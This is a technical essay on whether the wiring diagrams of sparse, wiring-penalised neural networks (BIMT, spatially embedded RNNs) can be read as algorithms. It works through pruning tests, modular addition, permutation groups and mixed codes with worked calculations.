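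Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, tested how this symmetry affects pruning. They trained an image classifier, removed between 10% and 80% of its weights, reset the rest to values from early in training and trained it again. Removing the smallest weights worked as well as their own method. But when they first rescaled the units at random, which does not change the network's function, different weights became the smallest, and removing those sharply reduced accuracy. Weight size was therefore a reasonable guide for pruning after ordinary training, but not after random rescaling. A wiring-length penalty also changes the scales, but does so systematically, according to length.

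Gonon and colleagues propose instead to score a weight by taking every path through it from input to output, multiplying the absolute weights along each path, and adding up the products. Both wires in the worked example score 1. A simpler option is to draw each line with a thickness proportional to weight times length. At the lowest penalty, this product is 3.16 for both wires, so they would look equally thick.

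The cut-off for active units has the same weakness when the units are ReLUs. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that multiplying a unit's activity by $s$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $s$ leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the unit's variance by $s^2$. The unit with the long input wire has a tenth of the variance it would have with equal weights, so it could fall below a fixed cut-off even though its effect on the output is the same. Multiplying the variance by the summed squares of the outgoing weights gives a measure that rescaling does not affect.

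### What small weights carry

For the crescent classifier, Liu and colleagues deleted the visible weights one at a time and redrew the boundary between the two classes. Every deletion could lead to wrong classifications, so all the visible lines were necessary, but this test does not show whether they were also sufficient. The pruning test on two formulas, in which BIMT did better than plain L1, comes closer to showing that. However, it used one threshold for the weights and biases of all layers together, so the threshold does not correspond to any particular line thickness in the diagram.

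In other networks, the effect of removing small weights depends heavily on the task. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) removed the smallest weights from small digit classifiers without retraining them. On the easiest task, telling 0 from 1, most models lost almost no accuracy even with 99% of their weights removed. Serious losses were rare and mostly occurred when more than 95% of the weights were removed from models that were barely large enough for their task. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) found that accuracy fell much faster on a hard task than on an easy one as the smallest weights were removed.

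The most detailed evidence for recurrent networks comes from Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*. They trained 24 fully connected networks on eight tasks that involve working memory, timing and producing sequences, then deleted the weakest recurrent weights all at once, without retraining. Performance was almost intact with 30% of the weights gone. The networks kept 72% of their above-chance performance with 50% gone, 35% with 60% gone, 10% with 70% gone, and none with 80% gone. A diagram of the strongest fifth of the connections in one of these networks would therefore be much tidier than the original, but it would show a network that cannot do the task.

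Removing the weak connections reduced the total input to each unit, which could by itself have hurt performance. Senthil and Chaudhuri tested this by strengthening all the remaining connections to restore the total, and performance got worse. They did much better by choosing at random which weights to remove, with stronger weights more likely to be kept, and strengthening each weak weight that was kept to make up for those removed. With 60% of the weights removed, this method kept 80% of above-chance performance instead of 35%, and with 80% removed it kept 31%. The weak connections therefore had a useful collective effect, which a random sample of them could partly reproduce.

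The importance of a connection also depended on activity. When two units are much more correlated than their direct connection would explain, they probably share information by other routes, so the connection is more likely to be redundant. Deterministically deleting the connections with the lowest scores on a measure that combined weight with activity preserved 54% of performance at the 60% level. Two lines of equal thickness can therefore differ in importance because of activity, which the diagram doesn't show.

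These were neither BIMT networks nor seRNNs. A network trained with an L1 or wiring-length penalty should tolerate losing its small weights much better, because the penalty has already pushed useless weights towards zero and concentrated the rest. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues note in *Growing Brains* that hidden units connected only to themselves can solve their 20 main tasks, so a sparse diagram for those tasks is not very surprising. They also trained BIMT networks on 84 harder tasks, from the same collection that Senthil and Chaudhuri used, and still found groups of functionally similar units close together. Deleting the weakest weights from those networks would be a good comparison.

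Many pruning studies train the network further after deleting weights. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) obtained working networks this way with as little as 0.1% of the original weights, before a sharp collapse. This result shows how small a network for the task can be, but it does not show that the small weights in the original network were unused, because further training could have adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for their loss.

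Small weights can also affect what a network represents. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on original and pruned language models and looked for matching features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. After pruning removed the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, 76.0% of the rarest features had a match, but only 14.6% of the most frequent ones did. Missing matches may partly reflect differences between the two autoencoders, so the percentages don't directly measure lost function. They do suggest that the smallest weights, which a diagram would omit first, can influence the features a model uses most.

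### Complete wiring maps in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with connectomes, which map the connections between neurons. Connectomes are now nearly complete for some brain regions, but even a perfect one would leave out how strongly each neuron responds to its input (its gain) and how active it is without any input.

A single unit that feeds back to itself is enough to show why this matters. Suppose the connection has a weight of 0.8, the outside input is 1, and at each step the unit's activity becomes its gain times the total input:

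$$r_{t+1} = g\,(0.8\,r_t + 1)$$

With the same wiring diagram, activity settles at 5 when the gain is 1, settles at 30 when the gain is 1.2, and grows without limit when the gain is 1.3.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory for large networks in which the wiring is known but the gains and biases are not. They found that recordings from a few neurons can be enough to infer the activity of the others. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes this line of theory as showing that many patterns of activity are compatible with one wiring diagram, and that a small set of recordings can settle which pattern occurs. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, had already argued that realistic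 models of spiking neurons remain underdetermined even with the best available connectivity data.

The fly visual system is the most encouraging case. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the fly's measured connections and trained the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses to detect motion. They report that its predictions for individual neurons agreed with measurements from 26 studies. The wiring was highly informative, but only when combined with an assumption about what the circuit is for. They also found that this approach is more likely to work when neurons have few connections, which is a point in favour of sparse artificial networks.

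Inferring a network's connectivity from its function is also unreliable. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* compared 47 simulated networks of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that all performed the same function acceptably. Four had very similar activity and performance but very different connection strengths, and in one a whole class of cells never fired.

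Researchers who study artificial networks have an easier job, because the biases, nonlinear functions and small weights are all in the model file. They can print the biases next to the units, name the function in the caption and test whether the small weights, drawn as faint lines, matter.

### Deleting the invisible lines

The simplest test is to delete the connections that a reader cannot see and measure the loss again. If the thickest line in a figure is 5 pixels wide and lines under a quarter of a pixel disappear, the cut-off for visibility is 5% of the largest weight magnitude in each layer. One sets every weight with a magnitude below the cut-off to zero, keeps the biases, and runs the network on test data without retraining, since retraining could produce a network that no longer matches the figure.

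If deleting the invisible lines barely changes the loss, the visible lines, together with the biases and nonlinear functions, are enough to produce the behaviour. Showing that someone can follow the computation requires stronger tests. If the loss rises a lot, part of the computation depended on connections too faint to see in the diagram. The long wire from the worked example would survive a 5% cut-off, because it has 10% of its neighbour's weight. If it were 21 times as long as its neighbour, it would have only 4.8% of the weight, and the test would delete it and silence the unit.

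Repeating the test at several cut-offs shows whether the result depends on using 5%. Comparing the two networks' outputs one input at a time also helps, since an average can hide a serious failure. If the invisible weights matter for only one input in a thousand, deleting them may lower accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points.

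## Reading an algorithm off the diagram: formulas, modular addition and permutations

If the visible lines in a diagram are enough to produce a network's behaviour, a reader can try to work out the algorithm from them. Liu and colleagues tried this with several BIMT networks. Their readings hold up well for formulas and the crescent classifier. For modular addition and combining permutations, they found real structure, but parts of their explanation don't fit their own measurements.

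### Formulas with known structure

Liu and colleagues chose formulas that had structure to find. One network was trained to produce two outputs with no inputs in common, $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$. Its diagram split into two parts, one connected to $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other to $x_1$ and $x_3$. Another network was trained to produce $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, and one of its hidden layers had only three active units, one for each square. The last network learned the distance between two points, $\sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$. One of its hidden layers had a single active unit, whose activity closely followed the sum under the root.

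The journal version of the paper gives the errors, averaged over five runs:

| Target | Plain training | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 |
| Shared squares | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 |
| Distance | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 |

These are mean squared errors, so the BIMT networks are typically off by about 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, which is accurate enough that it is reasonable to treat them as implementations of the formulas. On the last two targets, however, BIMT's error is about seven times that of plain L1, so most of the lost accuracy there comes from penalizing wiring length rather than from sparsity itself.

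Liu and colleagues also wrote out what the surviving weights compute. In the network with shared squares, squaring works like this, with $\sigma$ again standing for the SiLU:

$$x^2 \approx 0.35\,\sigma\big(1.41\,\sigma(2.64x) + 1.99\,\sigma(-1.80x + 0.05)\big)$$

One inner unit responds mainly to positive $x$ and the other mainly to negative $x$. Their sum is a rounded V, which the outer unit bends into something close to a parabola. At $x = -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5$ and $1$, the formula gives 0.97, 0.25, 0.01, 0.24 and 0.98. The network with independent parts instead approximates the square with a straight line plus a single SiLU, as tabulated in the previous section.

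A formula like this is useful because it can be wrong in ways that a reader can find. For the sine, Liu and colleagues give

$$-2.27x + 1.72\,\sigma\big(-0.91\,\sigma(-3.24x + 1.54) + 2.63\big) - 2.10$$

They label it $\sin(x)$, but it fits $\sin(\pi x)$, the function in the target. At $x = 0.5$ it gives 1.05, where $\sin(\pi x)$ is 1 and $\sin(x)$ is 0.48. At $x = 1$ it gives 0.30 instead of 0. Anyone with the formula can therefore predict, and then check, that the network makes its largest errors on the sine near the ends of the input range.

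### The crescent classifier

The classifier for two crescents of points, in which every visible weight proved necessary, passes the same kind of test. Liu and colleagues wrote down the whole network. It gives a point the score

$$s = 5.16\,u - 6.36\,\sigma(v - 0.86\,u)$$

and assigns it to one class if $s$ is positive and to the other if it is negative. Here $u = \sigma(1.44x_2 + 1.43)$ depends only on the point's height, and

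$$v = 1.72\,\sigma(1.34x_1) + 1.99\,\sigma(2.32x_1 - 2.07) - 2.47\,\sigma(-3.29x_1 - 0.17)$$

depends only on its horizontal position. There are 13 constants in total.

The two-line formula reveals more about the network than a picture of its decision boundary would. The slope of the SiLU never falls below about −0.1, so $s$ always rises with $u$, and $u$ rises with height for any $x_2$ above about −1.9. At each horizontal position, the answer therefore changes at no more than one height in that range, so the boundary can wiggle from left to right but can't fold back over itself. This prediction also covers points that were never in the data.

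### Why these networks were readable

In all of these networks, the inputs had meanings before training began, so a line from $x_4$ comes from a quantity that the reader can name and vary. If no visible path leads from $x_1$ to an output, the reader can predict that changing $x_1$ won't change that output, and can test this in seconds. The networks also had few enough units to write the computation out in full.

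Knowing the formula in advance helped Liu and colleagues just as much. In the distance network, a layer with a single active unit shows, even to someone who doesn't know the formula, that the output depends on the inputs through just one number, but not which number it is. The sum under the root, its square root and its logarithm all rise and fall together, so a unit that follows one of them closely will also follow the others fairly closely. Liu and colleagues plotted the unit's activity against the sum because they already had it in mind, and they confirmed that the rest of the network approximates a square root. Someone facing an unknown function would have had to come up with the candidate first.

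### Three modules that add modulo 59

Addition modulo 59 works like addition on a clock with 59 hours. The sum of 40 and 30 is 70, which is one full turn plus 11, so the answer is 11. Liu and colleagues gave each number from 0 to 58 its own embedding, a list of 32 values that started out random and changed during training. A network with two hidden layers took the embeddings of the two numbers side by side as input. The input units had no meaning at the start, unlike $x_4$ in a formula.

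The trained network got every sum right, and its diagram looked like a tree with three roots, which Liu and colleagues call modules A, B and C. When they plotted the embedding values that feed each module, the 59 numbers formed a circle for A and for B, and a three-dimensional bow tie for C. Earlier researchers had to process the embeddings mathematically to find such circles, but here they showed up directly on individual units. Liu and colleagues suggest this is probably because the L1 penalty also applied to the embeddings.

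They then knocked out one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. They took this as a sign that the modules cooperate in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction". As further support, they note that networks trained from other random starts usually had an odd number of modules, which would avoid ties.

The knock-out results are actually evidence against a simple majority vote. The point of error correction by voting is that the system survives the failure of one voter, and this network does not. The argument can be made exact. Suppose each module names one answer and the network gives the answer that at least two of them name. Since the network is always right, at least two modules must be right on every pair of numbers. Let $t$ be the share of pairs on which all three are right, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares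 on which only A, only B or only C is wrong. These four shares add up to 1. After the removal of A, the other two modules are both right on a share $t + a$ of the pairs. The average over the three possible removals is

$$\frac{(t+a)+(t+b)+(t+c)}{3} = t + \frac{a+b+c}{3} \ge \frac{1}{3}$$

This assumes that the network gets every tie wrong. If it broke ties at random, the average would be at least two thirds, but the measured average is 26%.

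The calculation assumes that knocking out a module only removes its vote. But setting the module's units to zero also gives later units a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, which could disrupt the other two votes. If it can, the three votes aren't independent.

### Adding up partial evidence

Research on ordinary networks suggests a better explanation. In most accounts of modular addition, the network places each number on a circle, at an angle of $2\pi k/59$ times the number. The frequency $k$ is how many times the sequence from 0 to 58 winds around the circle. In effect, the network adds the two angles and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

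$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{59}$$

where the sum runs over the frequencies it has learned. The correct answer gets the highest possible score, which is 1 for each frequency. The trouble is that some wrong answers come very close. With a single frequency, the two neighbours of the correct answer on that circle score 0.994. Other frequencies have different neighbours, so adding their scores together separates the right answer from the rest. For three frequencies chosen for illustration, the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one is as follows:

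| Frequencies | Lead |
|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 15 | 1.12 |
| 4 and 15 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 15 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.10 |
| 1 only | 0.006 |

A perfect calculator could work with any row of this table, but a trained network makes errors. If its other errors are around 0.3, it will be fine with three frequencies and often wrong with two. The network needs every module, even though no single module has to determine the answer.

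McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, make this precise. They prove that the lead tends to grow with the number of frequencies, and that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a reasonable lead. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10, although each remainder alone leaves many candidates. Since 59 is prime, there are no exact remainders, but each frequency still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. On this view, removing one module leaves the network with a short list of candidates. If its answers were spread evenly over them, accuracies of 15% to 34% would correspond to lists of about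 three to seven numbers. Guessing among all 59 would give 1.7%.

McCracken and colleagues also found that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings use all the available frequencies (29 for a modulus of 59), while trained embeddings or extra layers reduce the number to a handful. The BIMT network has both, so it might have used only a few frequencies even without a wiring penalty. The penalty may mainly have sorted them into separate places where a reader can see them, which would still be useful.

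A bow tie curve appears when one coordinate goes through two cycles while another goes through one. Module C may therefore carry two frequencies, in which case the three visible modules would not correspond to three sources of evidence.

"Voting" can still apply in a weaker sense, in which the units' scores are added together. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use "majority voting" this way to describe networks with one hidden layer of 512 units that add modulo 23. Each unit adds a wave of scores across all the possible answers, made up of the right signal plus noise that depends on the unit's frequency and phase (where its wave starts). *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports that each unit settles on a single frequency during training. With enough units at every frequency, most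 of the noise cancels. In the idealised version that He and colleagues solve exactly, this leaves a peak at the correct answer and two peaks half as high at twice each input. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the main peak is at 13 and the false ones are at 6 and 20. If Liu and colleagues meant this kind of voting, the one-third bound doesn't apply, and an odd number of modules would have no particular advantage because sums of scores rarely tie.

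Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measurements in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 31, then filtered the input weights to keep only some of the 15 possible frequencies. Accuracy fell gradually as they removed more frequencies, from 97% with the eight strongest to 86% with six, 57% with four and 23% with two. The last figure is close to the BIMT network's accuracy with two modules. The match may be a coincidence, since Sager's networks had a different modulus, no wiring penalty and more frequencies to begin with.

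### Circles that fit two algorithms

Even the circles don't determine how the network combines its inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which Liu and Tegmark wrote with Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas, describes two algorithms that start from the same circular embeddings. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply values from one input by values from the other. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle, and then works out the answer from the direction of that point. This needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can produce easily. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the scores that the two algorithms produce. With a frequency $k$ and a modulus of 59, they are

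$$\text{Clock: } \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59} \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}$$

The extra factor is a weakness in the Pizza algorithm. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and has hardly any direction. For two numbers that differ by 29, the signal at frequency 1 is 2.7% of its full strength. At frequency 4, the same two numbers are almost in the same place on the circle, and the signal is at 99%. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that some give a strong signal for the pairs where others are weak. This is another reason why removing a module could be so damaging.

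After a knock-out, a Pizza network's errors should concentrate at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, while in a Clock network the difference should matter little. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by sorting the errors behind their three percentages by that difference, but the percentages alone are consistent with either algorithm. Sager and colleagues ran a related test on their own networks and found almost no dependence on the difference, which suggests the Clock formula. The BIMT network has a similar design, with two hidden layers and the inputs side by side, so it may well behave the same way.

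The same algorithm can also produce very different diagrams. Sager and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that rescales the learning signal to have equal size for every unit in the first hidden layer. About 154 of the layer's 256 units were effectively in use after ordinary training, judging by the strength of their outgoing weights, compared with 254 after the modified version. A drawing would show 84 nearly unused units in the first network and none in the second. Yet both networks used the same periodic computation, and in both cases a sum of waves fitted to the training examples classified every new pair correctly. The fitted waves explained only 57% and 42% of the variation in the networks' scores, though, so the algorithm accounts for the networks' answers much better than for the scores that produce them.

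BIMT diagrams vary as well. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to the starting weights, the modules mostly stayed in place, but the wiring from the second hidden layer to the output changed considerably. In the journal version, they list sensitivity to random seeds among the method's limitations but argue that the shared global structure might be enough for interpretation.

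### Permutations of four objects

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a third. The 24 permutations of four objects form the group $S_4$. Liu and colleagues trained a BIMT network to take two of these permutations and output their combination, which it did perfectly.

Only nine of the 32 embedding units stayed active. Liu and colleagues describe this as "exactly agreeing" with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that represents the elements of a group as matrices. Each permutation has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For $S_4$, 3 by 3 matrices are enough, and each has nine entries.

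There are nine units and nine entries in a 3 by 3 matrix, but the units can't each hold one entry. One of them holds the permutation's sign, which is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. (A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd otherwise.) The sign is a representation in its own right, with 1 by 1 matrices. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) lists it separately from the larger "standard" representation for $S_5$, the permutations of five objects, and the two are also separate for $S_4$. The sign can be calculated as the determinant of the 3 by 3 matrix, but that requires multiplying entries together, and no weighted sum of the entries produces it. So at most eight units are left to hold the nine entries.

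Liu and colleagues tested the idea in the appendix. They looked for the weighted sums of matrix entries that came closest to the learned embeddings, and measured the squared error as a fraction of the embeddings' total squared size, so that 0 would be a perfect match and 1 would mean the fit explained nothing. The lowest error was 0.56, and it was the same from 100 random starting points. They concluded that the embedding is not a linear transformation of the 3 by 3 representation and conjectured that it combines several representations. They also found it sparser than the matrices. By an entropy-based count, about 80 of the 216 values in the table of nine units and 24 permutations were effectively in use, compared with 108 to 153 for three versions of the matrices. The main text of the journal version still presents the nine units as exact agreement with the theory.

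### Matrices or cosets

They also say that the active units "correspond to subgroups or cosets". A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two gives a permutation that is also in the set. For example, the six permutations in $S_4$ that leave object 4 where it is form a subgroup. Its cosets are shifted copies of it, such as the six permutations that move object 4 to the first position. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary networks use matrices or cosets to combine permutations.

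*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, argued that a network with one hidden layer, trained to compose the 120 permutations of $S_5$, does so by multiplying matrices. In their account, the embeddings are a memorised table that turns each permutation into its matrix, the hidden layer multiplies the two matrices, and the output layer compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. They extracted the matrix product from the activity of the hidden units, and the network's scores agreed with the theory's predictions.

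Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found that, for most hidden units, the input from one of the two permutations was almost constant within each coset of some subgroup.

One of their examples shows how this can work. Suppose a unit has to help decide whether the combined permutation takes object 5 to position 1. The first permutation takes object 5 to some position $i$, and the second takes whatever is in some position $j$ to position 1. Object 5 ends up in position 1 only if $i = j$. The unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first permutation, depending on $i$, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second, depending on $j$, so the two inputs cancel exactly when $i = j$. A ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a partner unit with all the signs reversed.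 If both units output zero, object 5 has gone to position 1. Knowing the answer for all 25 combinations of object and position identifies the permutation, without any unit multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it amounts to multiplying 1s and −1s. They explained that the scores had seemed to support it because a network that counts how many cosets two permutations share will produce scores that correlate with those the matrix theory predicts. Their interventions on 128 networks also fitted the coset account. Reversing the sign of the input from one permutation reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes partner units unnecessary, lowered the loss.

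Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both sides had seen part of the same structure. For $S_4$, the four objects can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that every permutation becomes a rotation or reflection with its own 3 by 3 matrix. Suppose a unit's value is how far along a fixed direction one particular corner ends up. This value is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as the matrix account requires. But the corner can only end up in four places, so the 24 permutations fall into four sets of six with the same value, and those sets are cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a function is both a weighted sum of matrix entries and constant on cosets only if it has this form.

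The combined account also explains why networks learn one of two same-sized representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other, which had puzzled researchers. Networks learn representations more often when the circuits are smaller, and a complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of points that the representation rearranges. The smallest such set of points has five members for the representation learned more often and ten for the other, so their circuits need 25 and 100 units respectively.

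Wu and colleagues also criticize the interventions. They repeated them on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing the tests is therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them would have been strong evidence against it. The combined account is also incomplete, since Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained on $S_5$, using a strict test based on proofs.

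Nobody has applied this analysis to the BIMT network, but part of it looks promising. If the chosen direction runs from one corner of the tetrahedron to another, the unit's four values are 1, −1, 0 and 0 after rescaling. In the embedding that Liu and colleagues plotted, every unit except the sign unit is likewise close to 1 or −1 for some permutations and zero for the rest. But eight such units would be exact weighted sums of matrix entries. Together with a sign unit of similar scale, they would leave an error of only about 0.2, because the sign unit would contribute 24 of the 120 non-zero values. The measured error was 0.56, so unless the sign unit is much larger than the others, some of the others must draw on different representations, as Liu and colleagues conjectured.

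### Many explanations for one small network

The competing explanations so far have come from different research groups with different ideas. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked how many explanations a systematic search would find for a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network this size is small enough to show every weight in one small diagram.

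Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible part of the network to see if it could do the job alone, and 85 parts did so perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to label the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the units' activity. They found 536 ways on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". These have different intermediate steps, so it should matter which one a network uses. To test for an intermediate step, they changed the activity of the units that supposedly carried it and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

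As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not solve the problem either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit.

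These numbers somewhat overstate the difficulty for BIMT. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different units, and many explanations can fit a task with only four basic input combinations. The formula networks have to match a curve across a range of inputs, which rules out far more candidates. Sparse training should also help, because if every visible weight is necessary, as in the crescent classifier, fewer smaller parts of the network can do the task alone, and it is clearer where the computation happens.

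The three modules for addition are plainly visible and the network needs all of them, but how they add is still uncertain because the published evidence fits both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since several explanations may work equally well for that. It matters more when the explanations lead to different predictions for an untested case, such as which sums a network will get wrong after losing a module.

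## Several variables on one unit: mixed and superposed codes behind sparse wiring

The BIMT formula networks were easy to read partly because many of their units computed a single quantity, such as the square of one input. A wiring-length penalty doesn't require this. Units in the seRNN, which was also trained with such a penalty, respond to mixtures of task variables, and no single unit in the small BIMT transformer holds the number that the whole task depends on.

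### Goal and choice in spatial networks

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg and colleagues) compares 1,000 seRNNs with 1,000 recurrent networks that had a plain L1 penalty. All the networks had 100 units and were trained to remember a goal and choose the option that led closer to it. According to the 2022 preprint, the seRNNs were more modular by an average of 1.07 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random seRNN is more modular than a random L1 network about 78% of the time. Units with information about the goal also clustered in space.

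The seRNNs had more modular wiring than the L1 networks but a more mixed code. If some units handled the goal and others the choice, as the evidence above suggests, units that responded strongly to one variable would respond weakly to the other, and the two selectivities would be negatively correlated across units. At the moment of decision, this correlation was −0.303 in the L1 networks and only −0.057 in the seRNNs. The same qualitative conclusion, that seRNNs combine modular small-world wiring with a mixed-selective code, appears in the abstract of the 2023 journal version.

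The correlation can be near zero even if many units don't mix the two variables. Suppose each unit either responds to a variable or doesn't, and half the units respond to each. Then no unit responds to both at a correlation of −1, and a quarter do at a correlation of 0. The two measured values would correspond to 17% of units in the L1 networks and 24% in the seRNNs. Real selectivity comes in degrees, so these aren't estimates of the true shares, but they suggest that the difference between the groups is moderate.

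The preprint also contains evidence against the idea that wiring pressure causes mixing. In both groups, stronger penalties separated the two variables more. Each group's average therefore depends on which penalty strengths it includes, and a fairer comparison would match the networks on accuracy and sparsity. The results support the narrower claim that spatial modules can coexist with a mixed code.

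They also don't show superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Two variables on 100 units are far below that limit, even counting every possible goal and choice as a separate feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns that many researchers conflate the two ideas, which has sometimes led to confused research proposals. To find superposition in an seRNN, one would have to look for many more features and check whether their directions in the space of unit activity overlap, which the strength of each unit's response doesn't reveal.

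### A slope that no single unit holds

The BIMT transformer receives one example, $x_1$ and $y_1 = wx_1$, followed by a new number $x$, and has to predict $wx$. The prediction depends on the slope $w = y_1/x_1$. The trained network was accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.00018 (0.00007 without BIMT), and its diagram made the active units easy to find.

Liu and colleagues looked for the slope among the active units at one point in the residual stream of the last block. Several units were correlated with it, but none determined it. When they plotted unit 8 against unit 9, and unit 11 against unit 19, they found that each pair carried information about the slope, but nonlinearly. They mention earlier work in which ordinary transformers encoded the slope linearly. The two findings may be compatible, since a weighted sum of all the active units might recover the slope even if no weighted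 sum of two units does.

In a second version of the task, $x_1$ could be close to zero, where dividing by it breaks down. Predictions were good when $x_1$ was large in magnitude and poor when it was small. Three units were correlated with the slope, but again no single unit was enough to predict it. For one pair, the plane of joint activity had four regions with abrupt changes at the borders.

A code like this need not be messy. Suppose one unit carries $x_1$ and another carries $y_1$. Each unit has a clear meaning, and together they determine the slope $w$, but only through their ratio, which is nonlinear. If $w$ and $x_1$ are both spread evenly between 1 and 3, the unit for $y_1$ has a correlation of 0.69 with $w$. Someone looking for the slope would then find a unit that is correlated with it but doesn't determine it, as Liu and colleagues did. The diagram can't confirm or rule out this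 explanation, but they could test it by checking how well $x_1$ and $y_1$ predict each unit's activity.

### Two features and one long wire

A wiring-length penalty may reward a network for putting several features on one unit, because those features can then share a long connection. We can use a small example to work out when sharing reduces the penalty.

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1 and never both 1. The network has to carry them through four layers of weights. Connections in the second layer have length 10, and all other connections and biases have length 1. If each feature has its own chain of four weights, each equal to 1, then each chain adds 10 + 3 = 13 to the penalty, for a total of 26.

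Alternatively, the first layer can combine the features into $h = a + 2b$ and send $h$ along a single long wire. Two units at the other end compute

$$u = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(h - 1)$$

and the outputs are $u - 2v$ for $a$ and $v$ for $b$. When $a$ is active, $h$ is 1, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0, so the outputs are 1 and 0. When $b$ is active, $h$ is 2, $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 1, so the outputs are 0 and 1. The penalty is 3 for the first layer, 10 for the long wire, 3 for the next layer with its bias, and 4 for the last layer, which makes 20. With these weights, sharing is cheaper whenever the long wire is longer than 4.

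But the units are ReLUs, so the network can also make its long wires thinner and its short ones thicker. In a separate chain, the product of the four weights has to stay at 1, and the penalty is lowest when all four wires contribute equally. The long weight is then 0.18 and the short ones are 1.78. Each chain adds $4 \times 10^{1/4} = 7.1$, for a total of 14.2. For the shared version, let $q$ be the factor by which the network rescales the signal at the far end of the long wire. With every other scale at its best value, the penalty is

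$$2\left(\sqrt{30q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}} + \sqrt{3 + \frac{3}{q}}\right)$$

The minimum is about 16.5, at $q = 0.45$. Separate wires now give a lower total. Using $h = a + 2.5b$ instead reduces the shared total only to about 16.4.

Sharing loses its advantage because, after rescaling, the single shared long wire adds about as much to the penalty (3.7) as the two separate ones (3.6). The other wires and the bias add 10.7 in the separate version and 12.9 in the shared one, which needs extra connections to tell the features apart. A longer wire doesn't change the result for this code, because at any length $L$ the lowest penalty is $8L^{1/4}$ for separate wires and at least $8.7L^{1/4}$ for the shared version.

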